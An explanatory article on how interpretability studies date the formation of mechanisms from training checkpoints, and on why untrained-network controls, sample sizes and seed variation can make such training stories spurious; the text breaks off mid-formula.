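# Spurious training stories in interpretability: untrained controls, small samples and threshold choice

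## What is a training story, and how is it read off checkpoints?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Most of it examines finished models, but some studies examine one model at many points in its training and report when an internal mechanism appeared. For example, they might report when a group of components began to copy repeated text, or when information about grammar became readable from the network's internal numbers. A training story is a claim about when, or in what order, something formed inside a model. It is spurious if the evidence given for it does not support it. The mechanism may still exist, but the measurements don't show that it does, or that it formed at the reported time.

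### What there is to measure

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, a program sets them at random, which is called random initialisation. At each training step, the model receives a batch of text and predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word), and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. The step 0 checkpoint holds the weights from before any training, when the network has its full architecture but has learned nothing.

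As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then brings over information from each in proportion to its weight. Multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input. A circuit is a set of these parts that together produce some behaviour.

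A probe, a common tool for reading activations, is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from an activation vector *h*. In the linear case it computes *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where the researcher fits *W* and *b* on labelled examples and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it was not fitted on, then the activations contain information about word class. This does not show that the model uses that information, because later layers may never read it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

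A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled data. It approximates each activation vector as *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* form a large dictionary of directions, or features, and *z* is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. The standard form minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total size of the coefficients, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. The researcher then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

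Both tools were built for a single model and are harder to use on a series of checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that the same information can lie along different directions early and late in training, so a probe or autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. A curve can therefore dip because the tool no longer fits the model. To avoid this, some methods initialize each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder.

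### From a score to a date

The researcher usually starts by choosing a score that should be high if the suspected mechanism is present and low if it is absent. They compute the score at every checkpoint on the same test inputs and plot it against training steps or tokens. The curve often stays low for a while and then climbs. The researcher names an onset, the first checkpoint at which the score satisfies some rule, and proposes a mechanism whose formation would explain the climb.

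Researchers typically work out a mechanism in the finished model, derive a score from it, and then apply that score to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

### The standard example: induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given a text of the form "A B ... A", it raises the probability that the next token is B. The simplest version uses two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second A, the later head can then attend to the position where the recorded token is A, which is the position of B, and copy B into the prediction. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

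The training story about these heads comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers over training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. For each head, they computed a prefix matching score, which is the average share of its attention, on random repeated sequences, that goes to the token an induction head should attend to. For each model, they computed an in-context learning score, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the model gains from the additional text.

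Both scores changed suddenly and at the same time. In models with more than one layer, the gain from context rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 nats during a narrow window early in training, then stayed there. Induction heads and a small bump in the loss curve appeared in the same window. The window is roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the paper's general description, but about 1 to 3 billion in its notes on the small models. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed none of these changes.

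On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models became much better during the window at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Curves that rise together are weak evidence of cause, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. They had only one training run per model and about 15 snapshots of each large model, and with so few snapshots a coincidence in time means less. Some other change, such as the model learning to chain layers at all, could have produced both the heads and the gain from context. To test for cause more directly, they altered the architecture so that a single head could mix in information about the previous token, which lets the circuit form within one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning they otherwise lacked,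 and in deeper models the change came earlier. They also removed heads from small models and found that, in those without multi-layer perceptrons, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They rated their evidence for large models as correlational.

### Public checkpoints

Anthropic had trained those models itself. Few outsiders could do the same until *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 language models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The release includes each model's weights at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then at every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. All the models were trained on their data in the same order, and a user can reconstruct exactly which data a model had been trained on by any given step. Earlier public suites offered far fewer checkpoints,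 with one for GPT-2, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo.

Downloadable checkpoints let researchers study a model's training history without training the model themselves. Training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model took 64 high-end graphics processors, while downloading its checkpoints and running a few thousand test sentences through each takes much less computation. The Pythia paper includes a training story. From about step 65,000, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training data. This correlation was absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models.

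The spacing of public checkpoints limits what anyone can see. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and only one public checkpoint, step 2,000, lies inside it. Pythia may not share the timing of Anthropic's models, but the spacing has caused trouble. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too sparse to follow induction heads as they formed, so it trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps. The new model saw the same data in a different order, so its training run was not the one behind the public checkpoints.

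Other checkpoint suites start later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with two other open models of similar size, OLMo and OLMoE. It scored each attention head by the ratio of its attention on the correct earlier token to its attention on an average other position, measured over 2,000 synthetic "A B ... A" sequences. It counted a head as part of the induction circuit once the ratio passed 50. By that rule, the circuit was present in OLMo at 23 billion tokens and in OLMoE at 20 billion. OLMoE's public checkpoints begin at 20 billion tokens, so we can conclude only that its circuit had formed by then.

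Xu also compared the heads that passed the rule at formation with those that passed it at the end of training. The two sets overlapped by about a third, because many early induction heads stopped passing and others started passing later. "The induction circuit formed at 23 billion tokens" therefore refers to a group of heads that changed during training.

### Why researchers want training histories

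The best-known argument against explaining a finished model without asking how it developed is Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, when she was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University. Such explanations may be pleasing but wrong, like folk tales about how an animal got its spots. A structure in the final model may be left over from an earlier stage, as the human tailbone is, or may be a side effect of training with no function.

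Some neurons respond to a single class of input, and researchers once hoped to understand networks by cataloguing them. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and then traced them to the early phase of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite this history in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper arguing that a science of AI has to study training. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before a run ends, to intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually to design training that produces chosen properties. Researchers can already predict overall loss well, and they have predicted internal structure in small settings. For example, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that uses the batch size and the length of the training texts to estimate when induction heads appear.

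Safety gives a further reason. If a dangerous ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on earlier checkpoints offer little assurance about the final model, and an internal sign that came first would be valuable. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such signs is retrospective, found by people who already knew how the run had turned out. (The advocates are a fairly close group. Saphra, Biderman and Barez are co-authors of both the survey and the position paper.)

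Saphra advised repeating the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, since this takes very little effort. She added that causal claims need interventions, and that claims based on training dynamics may also need experimental confirmation. This second part of the advice is harder to follow. With 154 checkpoints and dozens of possible scores, a researcher can plot many curves in an afternoon, and some will rise over training.

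### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose a score is 0.1 on early checkpoints and 0.6 on late ones. A researcher might write that the score rose, that the model learned something, or that a particular mechanism formed at step 2,000, and each claim needs different evidence.

The claim "the score rose" describes a measurement made with one tool on one set of inputs. Repeating the measurement on new inputs is enough to check the claim.

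Claiming that a model learned something requires knowing how it would have scored without training, because networks with random weights can score surprisingly well. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 8 trained models with 156 untrained runs before interpreting the training of a Pythia model as a phase transition. Probes add another difficulty because they are themselves trained, so a flexible enough probe can pick up a pattern that the model never represented in any useful sense.

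The claim that a mechanism formed at a particular step needs the most evidence. It requires showing that the mechanism does the work attributed to it, which usually means disabling it at several checkpoints and seeing what breaks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such a test on small transformers. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output barely changed the finished model's accuracy, from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, though, those heads had helped reduce the loss, so testing only the final model would have missed their role in training.

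A sudden jump in a score can also come well after the learning behind it began. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The circuit behind the correct answers grows gradually while test accuracy is still near chance, and accuracy jumps only at the end of that growth. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar mismatch for induction heads. Their scores jumped, but the training examples that had most influenced them were spread evenly over the run, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples inside the window of the jump. The paper's interpretation is that influence builds up steadily until it produces a jump in the score. If so, the date of the jump shows when the accumulation became visible, but is a poor guide to when the model was learning.

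A rising curve can suggest an unsupported training story for three reasons. An untrained network may already score above chance, by an amount that varies with the random seed or the layer, and that part of the score doesn't come from learning. If there are few test examples or only one training run, the change in the curve may be random variation. The apparent date of learning may also depend on the choice of threshold, especially when the researcher picks it after seeing the curve.

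## What does an interpretability method find in a network that was never trained?

Researchers often judge a probe by comparing its accuracy with chance, which is 50% if half the test sentences are positive and half are negative. A probe that scores 70% seems to have found information about sentiment inside the model, but it might also score 70% on a network with random weights. To check, the researcher runs the same analysis on an untrained control, which has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights.

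The practice goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers had randomised the network's weights, so looking plausible was poor evidence about what the network had learned.

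The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

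The paper recreates the effect with an untrained copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but it would not help with the paper's harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than an untrained network produces.

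### Why random weights can beat chance

A transformer starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Before training, these vectors are random, but every "dog" gets the same one. In a space of several hundred dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe can respond to one word and barely to the rest. A probe for word class can therefore learn from its labelled examples which words are usually nouns, with the network supplying only a distinct vector for each word. The probe will do well on new sentences too, because most of their words also occurred in the labelled ones.

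Whole sentences work in much the same way. Researchers often represent a sentence by the average of its token vectors. If *c*ₜ is the number of times token *t* occurs in a sentence of *n* tokens, and *e*ₜ is its embedding, then a linear probe with weights *w* computes

(1/*n*) Σₜ *c*ₜ (*w* · *e*ₜ).

The probe adds up a fixed score for each word in a review. It can give "wonderful" a positive score and "awful" a negative one, and classify many reviews correctly without a trained language model.

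The codes can survive a stack of random layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the original embedding stays in the sum. Random linear maps also do little harm to a linear probe. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, and if a layer multiplies every activation vector *h* by an invertible matrix *A*, a probe with weights *WA*⁻¹ gives the same output on *Ah* as a probe with weights *W* gave on *h*. Real layers also mix tokens and apply nonlinear functions, so some information becomes harder to read.

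*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) makes the corresponding argument for sparse autoencoders. If each input vector has exactly the sparse form *h* = *Dz* that an autoencoder is trained to find, multiplying it by *A* gives (*AD*)*z*. The directions change but the sparse coefficients stay the same, so an autoencoder can still be trained to find them.

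Random layers may also create some of this structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with a known sparse structure, and Gaussian noise, through a small random network. Autoencoders needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the structured inputs than the noise. At the network's output, this difference had mostly disappeared, and even the processed noise looked fairly sparse. They leave open whether preserving the input's structure or creating new structure matters more in a random transformer.

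### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a statistical test that uses random networks as the baseline:

1. Choose a statistic *T*, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and compute it for the trained model. Call the result *T*obs.
2. Create *B* networks with the same architecture, each with its own random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each one, including fitting a new probe, to get *B* null scores.
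4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as *T*obs) / (*B* + 1).

The added 1s count the trained model among the draws. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model's score would be one of *B* + 1 draws from the same distribution and, ignoring ties, would be the highest with probability 1/(*B* + 1). That is also the smallest possible *p*, however high the trained model scores. With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional 5% threshold. With 100 it is about 0.0099. The limit on false positives holds for any *B*, but when *B* is small, *p* can take only a few widely spaced values.

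This matters for studies that use public checkpoints. The Pythia suite, for example, provides one step 0 checkpoint for each model. Comparing a later checkpoint with that single control gives *B* = 1, so the smallest possible *p* is 0.5. A single control also can't be used to estimate how much untrained scores vary from seed to seed. Researchers can, however, generate more random networks without training anything. They need more of them to test several layers. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by twelve, and *p* can only get that low with at least 239 random networks.

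The researcher also has to choose what to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options:

- Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything to the score.
- Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests what those layers add.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any relation between activations and labels. A probe on a random network can pass this test easily, because word identity is related to the labels.
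- Rotating the activations at random tests claims about individual neurons. It is no use for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match.

### Three probing experiments

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks. Each task uses 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the probe on each part after fitting it on the other nine.

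In the first experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive. The trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the random networks at any layer. At the conventional 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might well find a difference there. Someone who had compared BERT only with guessing would have reported sentiment information in every layer and probably credited it to training.

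The second task was to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. The usual baseline for this task is a classifier that always gives the most common answer. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only these layers scored significantly above the random networks. Even these layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat the usual baseline. Many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so a classifier can often predict it from a random network's codes.

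The third used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a dataset of place names. A linear regression on the model's activations predicted each place's latitude and longitude. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in coordinates that the predictions account for, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. This control kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. *R*² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the last random layer, so the random layers preserved most of the geographic information. The trained layers scored higher than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores in the final layers.

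That number measures how reliably the trained layers beat the random ones, not by how much. It is large because the random scores varied very little, and the paper calls the improvement slight. The control kept the trained embeddings, so the experiment also can't show how much of the 0.45 came from training. Place names share pieces, such as "San" or "ville", that are more common in some regions than in others, and a regression could use these even with random embeddings. A claim about when geography appeared during training would also need fully random networks as a control.

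### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

With a probe, the researcher specifies what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own features, and it may seem less likely that a random network would yield thousands of features with sensible descriptions. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

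- the trained model
- the step 0 checkpoint
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred

The last version removes word identity, so two occurrences of "dog" no longer have anything in common. The researchers expected the features to become uninterpretable.

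Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them with automated interpretability. In this method, a language model reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what they share. It then reads other texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

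The trained and randomised models had about the same description scores in many settings. For the largest model the curves overlapped, while the version without word identity stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations did not clearly distinguish trained from randomised models either. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results. In the 1-billion-parameter model, even a tiny autoencoder that reconstructed the activations badly had about the same description score as the full-sized ones.

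Another common measure is the loss recovered when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It only makes sense for a trained model, because a random network predicts text very poorly with either the original activations or the reconstruction.

The features themselves were different, however. In the step 0 version of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "trainers". Its top examples included trainers at a tennis club, devices for practising medical tasks, and Asics running shoes. The generated description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", which fits the first example but not the last. Another feature, from a model with fully randomised weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and in Tony Stark. Descriptions like these can score well because the token is easy to recognise, even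 if the supposed concept is wrong.

Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, *H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Plotting entropy against the description score separated the trained and randomised models further. In random networks, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, while the trained model also had features that covered many tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy alone isn't enough to show that features are meaningful, since the version without word identity had the highest entropy of all and its features were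 meaningless.

Heap and colleagues think that features from trained models are more complex and abstract than those from untrained models, but that the average scores don't capture the difference. The scores do separate trained from untrained models in some settings. The gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games. Chess may be different because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data the way most words are rare in text.

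A high score can be wrongly credited to training. Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder on a model's activations at step 10,000, finds that most of its features have good descriptions, and concludes that the model has developed interpretable concepts by then. The same pipeline could have given a similar average score at step 0, before any training.

### Features that recur and features that were already there

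Another way to tell trained networks from random ones is to repeat the autoencoder training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%.

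They then repeated this with a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features failed to recur, across a wide range of similarity cut-offs. Yet descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, so measuring recurrence revealed a difference that the description scores did not. One possible explanation is that a random network offers little beyond token identity. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these autoencoders had 16,384 features, so each run may settle on a different selection of tokens.

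Feature stability is a useful check on a claim that training created a population of features, but a stable feature in a trained model can still be a simple detector for one word. Some types of autoencoder also produce much more stable features than others on the same model, so the result depends partly on which type is used.

Features can also have precursors at step 0. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and linked features across checkpoints when their activity on the same texts was correlated. In each model, they identified about 50 "carriers", features that persisted through most of the later checkpoints. Most carriers were present by step 1,000, and the paper's training story is that the model largely settles on this "scaffold" in the first 1% of training.

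Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of the carriers (35% in the smaller model and 31% in the larger) were already weakly active at step 0, though elsewhere their paper gives 39 or 40% for the smaller model. They conclude that early training partly amplifies structure already present in the random weights.

Word identity is a simpler explanation for some of this. Several carriers respond to particular symbols, such as the character that stands in for unreadable text, and a random network represents that character distinctly before any training. Judging whether a third is a lot also requires the same percentage for ordinary features that did not become carriers.

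A plain count of features can reveal little, as the paper's totals for the smaller model show. The autoencoders found 3,327 active features in the random network at step 0, 3,198 at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end of training. But the share of active features connected to a carrier, because they were active on a subset of the same tokens, rose from 2.3% at step 0 to 30.9% at step 1,000 and 63.7% at the end. This rise looks more like an effect of training, but part of it may follow from the definition, since the researchers chose the carriers because they persisted after step 0.

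### Random networks and random dictionaries

An untrained control randomises the network, but one can also randomise the method and apply it to a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, by holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest as usual.

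An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. In one baseline the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another they could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. In a third the encoder's weights stayed random. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is measured one feature at a time, using the features that best predict each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

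| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each of these scores comes from the best baseline for that measure, and no single baseline achieves all three. In 30 comparisons for each measure, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. So they usually did better, but often by less than one would expect if the scores depended on learning the right directions.

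The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. For a random direction *r* and any useful direction *u* perpendicular to it, the vector 0.8*r* + 0.6*u* satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *u*. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves room for a good deal of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with *u*, variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing accuracy fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

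The version with fixed directions is a cleaner test, and chance can explain its probing result. The benchmark picks the features that best match each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, and among that many, some will match by luck.

If an autoencoder ties with a random dictionary on Gemma's activations, that casts doubt on the claim that the autoencoder found the model's own features. The tie doesn't show how much Gemma learned, because both methods are applied to activations that contain whatever the model learned. If a random network ties with a trained one, that casts doubt on the claim that training produced the score. A study that trains an autoencoder at every checkpoint needs both comparisons to show that particular features formed during training.

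### Does a tie mean that nothing was learned?

Heap and colleagues caution against reading too much into their own comparison. A random network preserves the sparse structure of its input and perhaps sharpens it, so an autoencoder that finds this structure may be describing the network correctly. In that case, the features are real but don't come from training.

This seems right, and it applies to probes as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. The BERT layers that failed to beat the random networks still contain information about word class, much of which was available in the embeddings. The paper recommends looking at how far the trained model exceeds the control, since the control can't account for that part of the score. If the two score the same, the trained model may still contain the information, but the claim that it appeared at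 step 2,000 is harder to defend because a probe could already read it at step 0.

A trained and an untrained network can reach the same score in different ways, so a tie doesn't prove that training changed nothing. Suppose that 95% of the words in a test set always have the same part of speech. A probe on an untrained network could get nearly all of these right from the word alone. A probe on a trained network that had learned to use the whole sentence could beat it by only about five percentage points, and with a few hundred test words, noise could easily hide that difference.

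A better test would concentrate on the remaining 5%, with words such as "run" that are sometimes nouns and sometimes verbs. Knowing the word isn't enough to label these, so the probe needs information from the context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests this kind of contrast, with a target that a linear probe can't read from the tokens. A score that started near chance and rose during training would be much better evidence that the model had learned something about grammar. The test would still need an untrained control, because random attention heads also carry some information from neighbouring words.

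## Why does the untrained control itself move?

A researcher studying checkpoints can run an untrained control beside each one and plot the trained model's scores and the control's scores as two curves. The control's score often changes between measurements, even though the network has learned nothing. Its curve should be flat, because a random network has no training time and turns the same sentence into the same activations every time, as long as its weights stay the same. Untrained-control drift is any such change in the control's score across random seeds, layers, model families, test splits or reruns.

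Any slope in the control's curve comes from the measurement. The researcher may have drawn new random weights, picked different test examples, refitted the probe from a different starting point, or changed how they process the activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that reads concepts from the sign of each number in an activation vector after subtracting an average. On a trained Gemma model, an average over isolated tokens and an average over running text gave opposite signs for 48.5% of the numbers. Switching between the two changed the accuracy of a one-feature probe by about four percentage points, with the same model and data. A control could move in the same way if a study normalised it differently at each checkpoint.

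Limited numerical precision can hide movement. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, reports one set of control similarities in steps of 0.0001. Their standard deviation was 0.000046, less than half a step. Fifteen comparisons gave only three distinct values, so the study did not compute a standardised score from them.

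### Seeds

Some architectures vary much more between seeds than others. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used the activations of vision models to predict brain scans of eight people looking at 515 photographs. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures the share of the reproducible brain response that the predictions cover. The study compared four trained models with random versions of the same architectures, using four seeds for each.

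| Architecture | Trained | Random, average | Random, lowest to highest | Random, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.551–0.672 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.496–0.636 | 0.061 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.498–0.626 | 0.053 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.507–0.519 | 0.005 |

Every trained model beat all four of its controls, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the control's seed. For ResNet-18, it ranges from 0.055 to 0.176. Some of the paper's comparisons use only seed 42, which gave the lowest of the four control scores for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Averaged over the architectures, the gain is 0.177 against all four seeds and would be about 0.21 against seed 42 alone.

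The vision transformer (ViT) varied about a tenth as much as the three convolutional networks. The paper does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the transformer's first layer has 768 random filters, while the convolutional networks' first layers have only 64, so chance differences between filters average out more in the transformer. However, the random transformer scored high on a second set of synthetic images. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between those images and the architecture.

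Agreement between seeds also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test examples. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares convolutional networks with brain scans, using five seeds per condition. In the primary visual cortex, the untrained network matched the brain better than the conventionally trained one by 0.031 on a correlation scale, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.006. In a later visual area, every trained seed scored higher than every untrained one (the lowest trained score was 0.00865 and the highest untrained score was 0.00725). But the uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the variation between seeds. The interval for the difference ran from −0.014 to 0.004, which includes zero, so it is unresolved whether training improved the match in that area.

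### Architectures and model families

Nalagatla and colleagues also applied their method to random versions of three language models. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they looked for a dimension whose sign separated the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, and they counted a concept as found at 0.75. The random networks averaged 0.603 for Gemma, 0.608 for Qwen and 0.679 for Mistral. Eleven concepts reached 0.75 in random Mistral, and none did in the other two.

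Scores exceed 0.5 partly because the method picks the best of thousands of dimensions, and some will separate any group of words by luck. For random groups of 50 tokens in the trained models, the 95th percentile of the best score was between 0.63 and 0.65. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher control score to its smaller vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. They used one seed per model, so they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the seed.

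The trained models scored from 0.763 to 0.844 in the same comparison, well above their controls, so the paper's conclusion that its features require training seems to hold. An early checkpoint would be harder to judge, because a score of 0.65 would be above random Gemma but below random Mistral. A study that used Gemma's control for a Mistral checkpoint would overstate the effect of training by about 0.08, the difference between the two random models.

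Random networks of one architecture also arrange their inputs in similar ways. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) measured how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours, based on activations, two networks had in common. For random vision networks with the same architecture but different seeds, the share was between 0.72 and 0.89. It averaged about 0.54 for random networks from different architecture families, and was 0.09 to 0.28 between a trained network and a random one. The pattern was weaker in language models, where the share was 0.4 to 0.8 for random networks within a family, about 0.35 for those from different families, and 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and random networks.

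Training changes the arrangement a great deal, but the arrangement already has considerable structure before training. Across pairs of vision families, the overlap before training had a correlation of 0.69 with the overlap afterwards, and for language models the correlation was 0.91. Some of the agreement between two trained models may therefore come from their architectures. For claims that two models come to represent the world in the same way as they learn, the natural control is a randomly initialized pair with the same architectures.

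### The size of the random weights

Calling a network untrained leaves open how large its random weights are. Song and colleagues varied this deliberately in their 156 untrained runs. They kept the embeddings of trained models, replaced the weights in the layers above with random ones, and used standard deviations from 0.005 to 1. They then described each document at each layer by two numbers:

*u* = |δ|² / √(tr *C*²)  and  *d* = (tr *C*)² / tr *C*².

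Here δ is the difference between the document's average activation and the average for the other documents, *C* is the covariance of the document's token activations, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A large *u* means that the document's average is far from that of the others compared with the spread of its own tokens. The number *d* is roughly how many directions the tokens vary in, and it is exactly *k* if they vary equally in *k* directions.

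Most networks with small weights ended in what the paper calls the collapse region, with large *u* and small *d*. Most with large weights ended in the noise region, with small *u* and large *d*. Most deep-layer measurements fell in the collapse region for 58 runs, in the noise region for 90, and in the region that trained models occupy for 8. Two untrained controls can therefore lie on opposite sides of the trained model.

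In one of the two initialisation schemes, the switch from collapse to noise occurred between standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.04. The usual default for these architectures, 0.02, is inside that range. At this setting, the 24 untrained runs had a typical distance from their average of 1.38 powers of ten, or a factor of about 24. For the eight trained models it was 0.085, a factor of about 1.2. (The 24 runs covered eight architectures with three seeds each, so this scatter mixes the two.)

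The result also depends on which layer is measured. Activations in the untrained networks drifted in one direction from layer to layer, and some passed through the trained region. A researcher who measured only one layer could pick one where a random network looks trained.

### What happens when the control is subtracted

Researchers often subtract the control's score from the trained model's and call the difference the gain from training. If *T* is the trained score and *C* now stands for the control's score, then

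Var(*T* − *C*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*T*, *C*).

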